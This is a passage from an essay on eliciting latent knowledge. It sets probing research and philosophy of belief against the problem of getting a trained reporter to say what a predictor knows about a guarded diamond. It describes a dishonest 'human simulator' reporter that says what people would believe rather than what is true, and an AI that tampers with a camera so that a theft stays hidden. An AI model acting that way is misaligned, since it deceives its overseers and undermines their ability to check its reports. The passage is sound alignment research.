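The waterfall's labels correspond to what logicians call an interpretation, which specifies what each name stands for and which things each predicate applies to. Sentences are true or false relative to an interpretation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, so consistency is enough for truth in this sense. Putnam later used related theorems to argue that a theory's truth can't determine what its words refer to.

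Training a reporter on human answers amounts to looking for a way to match the words in those answers to things in the predictor's state so that the answers come out true. Suppose that in every training scene, a bolt in the pedestal stays where it is if and only if the diamond does. A reporter that maps "the diamond" to the bolt gets every training answer right. If a robber later swaps the diamond for a fake and leaves the bolt alone, the reporter will answer that the diamond is still there, because the bolt is.

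A reporter could also predict what a person would say about each scene and then choose an interpretation of the state that makes those answers true. It would look like a translator while giving the human simulator's answers. Consistency checks wouldn't expose it, because answers that are all true under one interpretation can't contradict each other.

Requiring one easily computed dictionary for all scenes excludes a reporter that invents a new one each time, but not one that tracks the bolt instead of the diamond, since the bolt is at least as easy to find. Excluding that reporter requires training scenes in which tracking the bolt gives a different answer from tracking the diamond.

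### Probes and usable information

People who study neural networks have argued about the same question for years, usually when discussing probes. A probe is a second model, trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers are tempted to say the network represents the property.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that if probes can be as powerful as we like, their success tells us nothing about the network. They used mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. Their network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and their property was a word's part of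 speech, T. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, provided that no two sentences produce the same ones. Therefore

I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; activations) ≥ I(T; sentence)

and the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would measure how much sentences reveal about parts of speech, which is a fact about language. The argument carries over to Life, where the starting board and the late board both determine whether the late board contains a glider. Both therefore carry all the information there is about it.

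Pimentel and colleagues used the strongest probes they could train, and compared BERT with a simpler system that ignores a word's context. For parts of speech, the probes extracted more information from BERT than from the simpler system in only five of eleven languages. In several others they extracted less. The theorem rules this out for the true amounts of information, so the probes, trained on limited data, must have failed to extract everything. The researchers concluded that the field needed a rigorous account of how easy information is to extract, but they didn't attempt one.

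Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. Choose a family V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Each method f takes x and gives a probability to every possible value of y, and its score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Let U_V(Y | X) be the lowest average score that any method in V can achieve, and U_V(Y | ∅) the lowest when the methods don't get to see x. (The usual letter is H, which is already taken here.) The usable information that X holds about Y is

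I_V(X → Y) = U_V(Y | ∅) − U_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose that half of a large collection of boards contain a glider at tick 10,000, and let V be the methods that read at most 100 million cells. Without seeing a board, the best method gives each answer a probability of one half and scores 1 bit. A method in V can search the late board, give the right answer with certainty and score 0, so the late board holds 1 bit of usable information. No method in V can run the simulation from the starting board within the limit. If no shortcut beats guessing, the starting board holds 0 bits of usable information, and the simulation has created 1 bit without adding any Shannon information. Encryption has the opposite effect. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a text encrypted with a known public key has the same mutual information with any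 label as the plain text does, but a program that reads ordinary language can use hardly any of it.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applied the measure to the difficulty of whole datasets, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon information. The result depends on V, so a claim about usable information is incomplete unless the writer says whose abilities V represents.

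Which of the reporter's resources is limited also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. This captures some of the effort of extraction. But if description length means the length of the shortest program, it is nearly the same for an early board as for a late one. Life's rules take only a few lines, so "run 10,000 ticks, then search" is barely longer than "search". A reporter limited in length but not in running time could therefore redo the entire simulation.

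An easier precaution is a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the network corresponds to the random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Pimentel and colleagues objected that this penalises memorising, although people memorise much of their language too.

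*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline, though it was invented for earlier models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how specific the controls have become. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct direct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One set of control probes was therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

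### Matching a network to an algorithm

Probing can't show whether a network uses the information the probe finds, so many researchers now intervene on the network as well. Suppose they think a network adds two-digit numbers with a "carry the one" variable. They run it on 27 + 64, which has a carry, and on 18 + 11, which doesn't. Then they copy the part of the activations thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the answer drops from 91 to 81, as it would in the algorithm, this counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The variable rarely sits in a few identifiable neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, and swap one or more of those coordinates.

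Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, passing this test shows almost nothing, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer produces each possible output. This is the same problem as Putnam's rock, even though the test includes interventions.

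The maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". They matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with random weights, and the swaps produced the algorithm's answer 100 per cent of the time. The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new cases may therefore reveal that a map is computing the answer itself, although some of the other maps did carry over to unseen inputs.

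The natural response is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't do much computing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the usual justification: later parts of the system can probably read linearly decodable information easily. In the 2025 experiments, linear maps followed the model's own progress during training much more closely than nonlinear maps did.

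But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that has learned English grammar. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and no other part of the model reads it. Another direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out the diagonal between that direction and the neuron's. If researchers replace a man's value along the diagonal with a woman's, the verb is pushed towards the plural, and the model appears to follow a rule that women take "are". Like the register in the labelled list when no part of the program reads it, the extra neuron has no effect on its own, but the map has connected it to the direction that controls the verb.

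Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They trained one for the nonsensical grammar rule in a real model and found one for a plausible hypothesis, the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping along the carry map changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 per cent on average, so deleting these two may have done slight damage. Models can also sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, the model is unlikely to depend on those dimensions to carry.

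### What a limit on the reporter establishes

If a reporter with a fixed budget answers correctly over a wide range of states, and no reporter with the same budget could do so from the predictor's inputs, then the run did work that the reporter needed and could not have done itself. Proving that no such reporter exists is usually very hard. A practical substitute is to train a second reporter of the same size on the inputs alone and see how much worse it does, though a poor result might only mean that the training went badly.

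Passing this test doesn't show that the predictor uses the fact or where the concept came from. The glider detector passes easily, although the Life program uses no information about gliders. The run did 99.97 per cent of the computing for the crowded board, but whoever wrote the detector supplied the 16 templates. To identify theft, the reporter would have to supply the *Theft Act 1968* and a good deal of judgement, however long the simulation had been running.

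A limit on the reporter's computation doesn't favour honest reporters over dishonest ones. A person can usually tell by glancing at the footage whether the diamond seems to be there, so a human simulator, which imitates that person, may need less computation than a direct translator that samples 50 billion points in the room. A limit low enough to exclude the direct translator could still allow the human simulator. This is a problem for any training scheme that penalises a reporter's computation.

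## Whether an implied fact is a known fact

A supercomputer that samples the simulated vault could find the diamond in about five milliseconds. People who accept that figure can still disagree about what the predictor knew before the search. On the broadest accounts of belief, it already knew everything the atoms imply, and the reporter only has to put this into words, while on stricter accounts it never knew anything about diamonds.

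### Worlds and maps

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. On this view, as in ordinary logics of belief, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world it hasn't ruled out, regardless of which sentences it has stored, if any.

Suppose the predictor's list of atoms includes 10²² carbon atoms that form a diamond on the pedestal. Every world in which the list is accurate contains a diamond there, so the predictor believes there is one. The account also gives a sensible answer about the niece in her aunt's house. If the list covers only the room, it is accurate whether the aunt is alive or has just died, so the predictor has no belief about whether the niece is stealing.

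The part about action is harder to apply because the predictor has no desires in the ordinary sense, and its forecast is the closest thing it has to an action. Suppose a second diamond lies in a drawer that nobody opens. The list rules out every world without this diamond, but nothing in the forecast footage depends on it. Stalnaker has also described knowing whether something is true as the capacity to make one's actions depend on whether it is true. The predictor seems to have this capacity even for the second diamond, because the forecast would depend on the diamond if somebody in the simulation opened the drawer.

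Many other philosophers regard belief as "a map by which we steer", according to Blumson's *Mental Maps*, which cites David Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* (1994) and a 1996 book by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. A map that shows Leeds north of Sheffield and Sheffield north of Nottingham also shows Leeds north of Nottingham. Someone who learnt the first two facts as sentences might never infer the third, but the map already shows it. (Blumson thinks the contrast with language is weaker than it looks, because maps and languages have the same kind of structure.) An atomic simulation is about the most detailed map of a room possible. If whoever has a map knows everything it shows, the predictor knows about the diamond.

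Lewis gives an example that makes this sound reasonable and then one that makes it sound absurd. A million small spots, each light or dark, can form a picture. The picture is nothing over and above the spots, so an inventory that lists the spots and leaves out the picture is still complete. In the same way, a complete list of atoms isn't missing a diamond. But Lewis also counts the properties that such a grid could have. There are 2 to the power of a million ways to fill it in, and every set of those ways is a property, which makes

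2 to the power of (2 to the power of 1,000,000)

properties. A Life board of a million cells has just as many, and "contains a glider" is one of them. Lewis makes the general point that most features fixed by small-scale facts are too complicated for us to detect, name or even think about one at a time. A predictor that believed everything its map shows would have a correct belief about every one of them.

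### Logical omniscience

In possible-worlds models, agents know every tautology and every logical consequence of what they know, as Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that the problem covers logically equivalent sentences as well as inferences, so an agent who knows a sentence also knows every equivalent one. In these models, once "glider" is defined exactly in terms of cells, a predictor that knows about the cells knows about the glider without inferring anything.

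In the earlier example, the robbers encrypted a message that mentions a blue van, then erased the encryption key. If the simulation can run backwards exactly, its final state implies the message's contents. On Stalnaker's account, the predictor therefore believes that the message mentions a blue van, even though extracting this fact would take around 10⁴⁸ operations.

The first part of Stalnaker's reply is that people who seem not to know a consequence of their beliefs actually don't know what some sentence means. On this view, the predictor believes that there is a diamond on the pedestal but doesn't know that the English sentence "there is a diamond on the pedestal" expresses this belief. That would make "direct translator" the right name for an honest reporter. But if somebody gives the predictor a perfect English dictionary and grammar, with "diamond" defined in terms of atoms, these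 and the list of atoms together imply that the sentence is true. If the predictor believes all the consequences of its beliefs, it now knows that the sentence is true without having examined any of the atoms.

The second part is that minds are fragmented. A person may have several separate states of belief and fail to combine them, believing p in one and "p implies q" in another without believing q in either. This explains many human mistakes but little about the predictor, whose state is a single list that already contains all the diamond's atoms. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which looks at how thinkers process their representations. That approach fits the predictor better, because the predictor lacks a procedure for finding diamonds in the list.

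Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) also distinguishes lack of access from ignorance. In his example, a chess player makes a move without realising that it allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz doubts that the player gave some chance to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, because he can't see what that situation would be. Perhaps the opponent's bishop can't move, or the attack isn't a threat, but no answer is plausible. Similarly, the predictor doesn't treat it as possible that the atoms it models form a room without a diamond. This counts against using impossible worlds, or the self-contradictory situations in Levesque's logic, to explain what the predictor lacks.

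Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of avoiding logical omniscience, and choose between them partly by what the model is for. All four can yield the result that a bare simulation doesn't know about the diamond:

- in the syntactic approach, an agent knows only the sentences on a given list, and the simulation's list mentions only atoms;
- in the awareness approach, an agent must also be aware of a sentence to know it explicitly, and the simulation has no concept of a diamond;
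- in the algorithmic approach, an agent knows what its own algorithm can work out when asked, and the simulation has no algorithm for diamonds;
- in the impossible-worlds approach, an agent may fail to rule out worlds where logic breaks down, including one with these atoms and no diamond.

The algorithmic approach makes it easiest to say what would change the answer, because the simulation plus a working detector does know.

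In a 2021 series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint looked for a way to tell, from a physical system alone, whether knowledge was building up in it. Flint argued that neither resemblance nor mutual information is enough. In the vault example, an exact copy of the vault in a sealed warehouse, diamond included, resembles the original better than any map does, but the copy doesn't know anything. And if mutual information were knowledge, a hard disk of raw footage would know at least as much as a detective who worked only from that footage, because computing on data can't add mutual information. A list of atoms scores extremely well on both measures, so neither shows whether the predictor knows where the diamond is.

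### What the Martians miss

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, discusses Martians who can predict everything people do without treating them as people. The idea comes from an objection by Robert Nozick. The Martians see particles rather than brokers and bids, but they can work out days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the Dow Jones average. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords will move.

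Dennett imagines Martians who can predict our behavior from physics alone, and thinks they may still miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders shares, countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett argues that beings who form theories and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs, so the Martians have the concept of belief but fail to apply it to us. The atomic simulation seems to be in a worse position, because it can step atoms forward without having that concept.

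The Martians can predict everything that happens, but they miss what different outcomes have in common. They can even work out what would have happened if the broker had dialled with a different finger. But a million such calculations would give them a million different lists of particles. To notice that the same thing happened each time, they would have to describe it as an order for shares.

Perhaps a fine-grained simulation lacks a compact description of the high-level facts it implies. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that data contain a pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than listing every item. His example is a grid of 900 dots, printed in alternating groups of ten black and ten white, with random errors. If the errors are few, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is shorter than listing all 900 dots. With enough errors, the rule saves nothing. A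 pattern is real even if nobody ever discovers the shorter description.

The diamond passes this test because giving its lattice, position and outline, and then how far heat has shifted each atom, takes fewer digits than listing 10²² complete positions. But the Martians don't need diamonds or gliders to compress their data. The shortest exact description of a crowded late Life board may well be the starting board, the rules and the number of ticks, with no mention of gliders. So a pattern can be real without appearing in the most compact description someone has.

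The speed of high-level prediction doesn't settle the matter either. Patterns in Life can work as computers, so one could play chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would cover about 10¹³ cells. Anyone who recognised the chess program could guess the next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. That's an excellent reason for us to look for the pattern, but the Martians don't need the shortcut because they can do the full calculation.

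*True Believers* describes a contest that suggests a better answer. An Earthling and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. From what she says, somebody is coming home within the hour with the boss and will buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating a huge number of other events, including a car five miles away slowing at a junction in time to avoid a crash.

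The Earthling needed only one side of a phone call to make the prediction. The Martian's method can't start from the call alone, because it needs the state of the particles. The Martian could consider every arrangement of particles that fits the call, but would first have to know which vibrations of the air count as saying that the boss is coming to dinner. So the Martians' predictions are complete only when their information is complete, and they can't start from a high-level fact or state one as a conclusion. The atomic simulation has the same limitation, because nobody can enter the fact that the robber has the diamond and is driving to the airport, and then run the simulation from there.

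A coarser description can be as useful as a finer one. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and expects fewer. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets with less work.

Dennett's definition of belief may imply that the simulation knows about the diamond, although his Martians seem to suggest that it doesn't. On that definition, a system believes something if the belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts what the system will do. Suppose we treat the predictor as wanting to forecast accurately and believing that the diamond is in the robber's pack. We can then predict, without doing any of its enormous calculation, that its forecast will show a diamond if the robber empties the pack in front of a working camera.

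Dennett objects to attributing beliefs when doing so doesn't help us predict anything new. Saying that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the world and believes it is already there predicts only that it will stay put, which we knew anyway. In the predictor's case, we could get the same forecast by thinking about the room and assuming that the predictor is accurate, so mentioning its beliefs may add nothing. But Dennett allows even a thermostat a very thin sort of belief. It is thin because the same device could control the water level in a tank, so little ties its states to heat. The predictor's states are tied much more closely to the room, since a list of 10²⁷ atoms would fit hardly any other.

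### One table instead of one answer

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use reverse phone books to show that the same information can be accessible for one purpose and not for another. These books list the same names and numbers as ordinary phone books, but in order of number, and early computer hackers prized them. People's memories work like this too. Asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, Jack can say at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but asked who lives in 23-H, Jack can't remember. So we can't simply say that Jack does or doesn't believe that she lives there.

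Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind with an access table. Each row gives a situation in which the agent has to choose what to do, and the information that the agent can use immediately in that situation. A table for the predictor might look like this:

| Situation | Information available immediately |
|---|---|
| Predict the next frame | where the atoms are, which implies that there is a diamond on the pedestal |
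| Is there a diamond? (no detector) | nothing relevant |
| Is there a diamond? (fast detector attached) | that there is a diamond on the pedestal |

Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a disorder of visual recognition whose case resembles the first two rows. She can't say how a slot is tilted, or hold up a card at the same angle, but she turns the card correctly when she posts it through the slot. The information is available to her for posting the card but not for reporting the angle. Likewise, the predictor can use information about the diamond's atoms to predict the picture correctly but not to answer a question.

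The third row doesn't require the answer to be stored in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who points out that some customers care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it to order. Similarly, a detector that takes five milliseconds is quick enough for most purposes.

Elga and Rayo think it's appropriate to credit an agent with a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief, though they offer no rule for how much is enough. They reject the view, which they find tempting, that an agent believes whatever appears in at least one row. That view would mean that the predictor believes in the diamond. For a diamond on a pedestal, the associated behaviour includes expecting it to sparkle under a lamp and to scratch glass, and mentioning it when somebody asks. A simulation without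 a detector gets the sparkle and the scratches right but can't mention the diamond.

Logical omniscience also remains within each row of the table. Elga and Rayo prefer to fill in the right-hand column with probabilities over possible worlds, so the first row includes the blue van along with the diamond. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) develops the idea into a theory of decisions in which further batches of "obvious" logical information become available as the agent's attention shifts. But the predictor has nothing that shifts its attention from atoms to diamonds. The second row may not belong in the predictor's table at all, because a predictor without a reporter can't receive the question. With a reporter, the table describes the two systems together.

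### Seven signs of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list seven features of a case that together would strongly suggest that a system knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they don't define knowledge. They don't regard any of the features as necessary, and they admit they can't test for all of them in an arbitrary system. Suppose the predictor is an atomic simulation with a trained reporter. The robber has put the diamond in a pack and placed a fake screen in front of the camera, and the reporter answers that the diamond is on the pedestal.

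| Feature of the case | Does it hold for the simulation? |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the real world | yes for a whole stone, no for a heap of powder |
| The answer given and the better answer are very different | yes |
| The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand | yes |
| The system understands how people use the relevant words | depends on what "understands" means |
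| The thing makes a difference to which predictions are best | yes, as long as it can affect the footage |
| Some feature of the computation reliably goes with the thing, and this correlation helps the system predict well | depends on what counts as a feature |
| On this input, the same feature makes the predictions much better than they would be if the answer given were right | depends on what counts as a feature, and on the footage |

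The language requirement includes doing tasks that involve predicting what people would say about diamonds, even in hypothetical cases. A simulation that contains people can do this by computing how the atoms in their throats move, as the Martians did with the broker, without connecting the word "diamond" with anything. If this counts as understanding, a simulation of the vault with a guard inside has it and a simulation without the guard doesn't, although both have exactly the same information about the stone. If understanding requires a connection between the word and the atoms, neither simulation has it until somebody adds a reporter. Christiano and colleagues also expect the system to answer correctly whenever people can tell what happened and a correct answer would lower its training loss. Only the reporter can meet this expectation, because the simulation has fixed rules and doesn't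 answer questions.

The diamond's location affects the predictions if, for example, the screen will later rip and reveal an empty pedestal. But it may never affect them. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a 2022 contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, includes a case in which the AI disconnects the camera from the world and connects it to a convincing simulation. The tampering may then stay hidden whatever anyone does, and the best forecast of the footage is the same wherever the diamond is.

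### Deleting the diamond

To find out whether the forecast depends on the diamond, we can edit the state and run the simulation again. Start with the genuine diamond in plain view on the pedestal, and delete its 10²² atoms. This leaves a hole of about 57 cubic millimetres with nothing in it, so the air will rush in with a small click unless we fill the hole with air first. The new forecast shows an empty pedestal. Other edits give different results:

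| Edit | Is there still a diamond in the vault? | Does the footage change? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the diamond from the pedestal | no | yes |
| Replace it with an excellent fake | no | hardly |
| Replace it with a diamond of a different cut | yes | yes |
| Delete it from the robber's pack while the fake screen covers the lens | no | not until somebody opens the pack on camera |

The forecast clearly depends on the atoms that make up the diamond. It's less clear that the forecast depends on their being a diamond, because the footage can change while they remain a diamond, and can stay almost the same when they stop being one. The test also requires somebody to find the diamond before deleting it, because the simulation doesn't mark these 10²² atoms as belonging together.

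If "a feature of the computation" can be any function of the state, then H(s), the function that returns whether there is a diamond, is a feature. It correlates perfectly with the diamond's presence, and when the real diamond is in view, the forecast is much better than it would be with the diamond gone. On this reading, the simulation has the two features in question whenever the diamond matters to the footage. If a feature has to be something the program computes, such as a variable or an intermediate result, the simulation has many features that carry information about atoms but none for the diamond.

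Allowing any function has odd results. Suppose a screen in the vault displays the robbers' encrypted message. The forecast shows the right characters because the state contains them, and different words from the robber would have produced different characters. The full state also determines what the message says. So the predictor would know that the message mentions a blue van, for the same reason that it knows about the diamond, even though no reporter could extract the answer. A limit on complexity would exclude the van, but somebody would have to choose the limit, and it would have to be high enough to allow a search of the whole room.

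Christiano and colleagues set no limit, and their other examples suggest that they want the generous reading. In one, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields. They think it should still answer yes when asked whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, although nothing in its description stays the same. ARC's contest rules allow the translation from the predictor's terms into human ones to be very complex and to take arbitrarily much computation. A training method that worked only for facts that are easy to read off would not satisfy them. This makes sense as a standard for training methods, but as an account of knowledge it is much closer to Stalnaker's than to the view that knowing a fact involves having worked it out.

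### Whether the predictor needs the concept

The 2021 report allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien and also assumes that it knows about the diamond. Some people argue that this works only if "diamond" is a natural concept for the predictor too, useful to it for roughly the reasons it is useful to us. Otherwise, they say, the problem has no solution, because nothing would make the direct translator a more natural way of reading the predictor than the human simulator, and nobody could specify the translator without already understanding everything the predictor understands.

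Two systems can track the same thing but work for different reasons. You might follow a famous footballer's location with a GPS tracker or by reading the news. The tracker is useful because people move continuously, so you can roughly predict where they will be in a minute from where they are now. Reading the news works because it connects the player's location with fixtures and family holidays.

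The atomic simulation is a counterexample to the claim as it stands. "Stable clump of atoms" would be a very useful concept for forecasting what happens in a vault, but the simulation never uses it. Yet a direct translator exists, and anyone who knows what diamonds are made of can write one. For the translator to work, the diamond must form a recognisable pattern in the atoms, but the predictor doesn't have to use that pattern. The claim could be weakened to require only that the predictor could have benefited from using the concept. This weaker claim is more plausible, and it matters most when nobody can write a translator and it has to come from training.

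Christiano and colleagues also consider an example in which the human concept is mistaken. People think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI models viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party and miasma is the only explanation people have, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because the pattern people call miasma reflects something real. The AI should not give that answer if a poisoner with a copy of the guest list made everybody ill. Christiano and colleagues concede that the boundaries are fuzzy and would never use this example as an argument against a training method.

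### A witness inside the simulation

Suppose a guard is in the vault when the robber takes the diamond. The simulation includes every atom of the guard's brain, so if a simulated person can know anything, the simulated guard knows about the theft. This may not mean that the predictor knows about it, even though the simulated guard is part of the predictor.

But the simulation may contain other people, such as the owner, who is at home watching the footage and believes that the diamond is safe. If all the beliefs of simulated people belonged to the predictor, it would believe both that the diamond is safe and that it isn't. Real people sometimes have contradictory beliefs. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard. Both of those beliefs guide the same witness, whereas the guard's and the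 owner's beliefs each guide only the person who holds them. The predictor doesn't use either person's beliefs to work out where the diamond is.

In a simulation of a diamond theft, we can edit the guard's memory and the contents of the robber's pack separately. If we change the guard's memory to that of a quiet night and rerun the simulation, the guard tells the police that nothing happened, but the diamond is still in the robber's pack. If we leave the guard's memory alone and delete the diamond from the pack, the guard reports a theft and the police find an empty pack.

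John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, raises a similar question. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some philosophers replied that following the rules might create a second mind that understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't. By the same reasoning, the guard's knowledge would exist inside the simulation without being the predictor's own.

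The case would be different if the predictor relied on what the inner mind knew. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that learns what kinds of object its world contains and then trains a smaller model to simulate them faster. That inner model may have latent knowledge of its own, and a reporter would have to solve a smaller version of the original problem to extract it. Because the predictor uses the inner model to make its forecasts, it seems fair to credit the predictor with what the model knows. The guard plays no part in making the forecasts and is only one of the things the predictor forecasts.

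A reporter could still use the guard by editing the simulation so that a detective walks in and asks what happened. The guard would answer in plain English, and nobody would have to define "diamond" or "theft". But the guard can only report what a person in the room would notice, so a robber who fools the guard also fools the reporter. The reporter could instead add a jeweller with a magnifying glass to say whether the stone is real. Then the knowledge of how to tell a diamond from glass would come from the jeweller, whom the reporter put there. In effect, the reporter would have added a diamond detector made of about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, which would run very slowly because each simulated second would take roughly 10⁴⁵ operations.

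## Finding a reporter when nobody can write the detector

A programmer who writes a diamond detector has to know what diamonds are made of, and so does a jeweller added to the simulation. If nobody knows which pattern of atoms to look for, the usual alternative is to train a reporter on examples. People label the scenes they are sure about, and gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, gradually adjusts the reporter's parameters until its answers match the labels.

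The direct translator and the human simulator both match the labels perfectly when the labellers make no mistakes. When a labeller does make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator is penalised for being right, so if anything the labels favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that the labels came from people looking at footage, so a program that imitates those people is in a sense the correct way to produce them.

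Better labels would expose some bad reporters but not all of them. People with AI assistants could correctly label some scenes that would otherwise have fooled them, and the original human simulator would get those scenes wrong. A reporter that imitates people with assistants would get them right, but it would still fail if the vault's AI used a trick that even those people didn't understand. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen because gradient descent may find a way to predict well that takes less computation than anything resembling science.

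People could also try to adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but this helps much less if the predictor works at a low level. Someone who learned to predict with a list of atoms and the rule F would predict the footage correctly, but nothing in their model would be called "diamond". Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that runs our universe. They think the match between the code and everyday things might "click into place" once somebody found it, perhaps after a few years of work, but they don't yet have the procedure they want for recognising the right match.

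### Objects inferred from counts

Their Game of Life appendix writes out both reporters as short programs. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the counts with a small table of objects. A "D" has five cells and moves diagonally. An "E" has 13 cells, moves along a row or column at twice D's speed, and is much rarer. When people can't identify something, they call it "Active" if its count keeps changing and "Stable" if it doesn't. Judging by its size and movement, D is the glider, but nobody in this world has seen its cells.

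Both reporters answer questions about the probability that a certain object is in a certain place at a certain time. The intended translator, which is the direct translator for this world, looks up the object's cell pattern in a table. It then goes through every grid history to which the predictor gives a nonzero probability, and adds up the probabilities of those that contain the pattern at that place and time. The human simulator goes through the same histories but uses only the block counts from each. It works out which objects people would infer from those counts, and averages the answers people would give.

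Suppose the earlier counts fit only histories that leave a boat in the middle of an otherwise empty block, though no person could work this out. For the next 300 ticks the count is five. The intended translator checks for D's pattern, doesn't find it, and gives D a probability of zero. The human simulator uses only the row of fives, which could come from a D or from something Stable, so it divides the probability between them.

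Looking for a five-cell pattern takes little work, so the intended translator is the simpler program here. Christiano and colleagues then imagine that the objects people care about are much bigger. The translator's table has to specify every cell of each pattern, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the object's size, speed and usual behavior. For an object of 10¹³ cells, the table entry could take up to 10¹³ bits, while recording the object's size takes 44. The translator also has to compare every cell of the object with the grid, so its running time grows with the number of cells. The human simulator's running time grows more slowly if people's observations become coarser as objects get bigger.

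The argument applies only to patterns that nobody can describe briefly, and it assumes that the translator checks every cell. Neither is true of a diamond, because its lattice repeats. The template stays the same size however big the stone is, and a detector can find the stone by sampling the room. A better example from the 2021 report is counting the people in a room from low-level physics. The definition of "person" has to be restated in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, and it may get longer at each stage.

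### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that developers could add during training to make the human simulator score worse. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a world where it fails. This world has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely.

A penalty on complexity seems promising because the human simulator must contain people's whole model of the world, including how the things in it affect one another, while the direct translator only has to define each concept. The builder could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question. But the penalty fails under the scaling argument, because the definitions may grow with the predictor's level of detail while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues concede that the definitions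 can't keep growing forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

The builder has a better case for penalising computation time. Working out what a piece of footage implies can take a lot of inference, and the predictor has already done similar inference on its own variables. The direct translator can reuse the results, and the computation this saves may grow as the predictor gets bigger. The breaker replies that the training scenes might not require much inference. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message, but probably neither reporter could make them. The penalty could work if developers found enough scenes where the answer was hard to infer from the footage but easy to read from the predictor's state. People would also have to know the answers to label them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out this approach and left it for further research.

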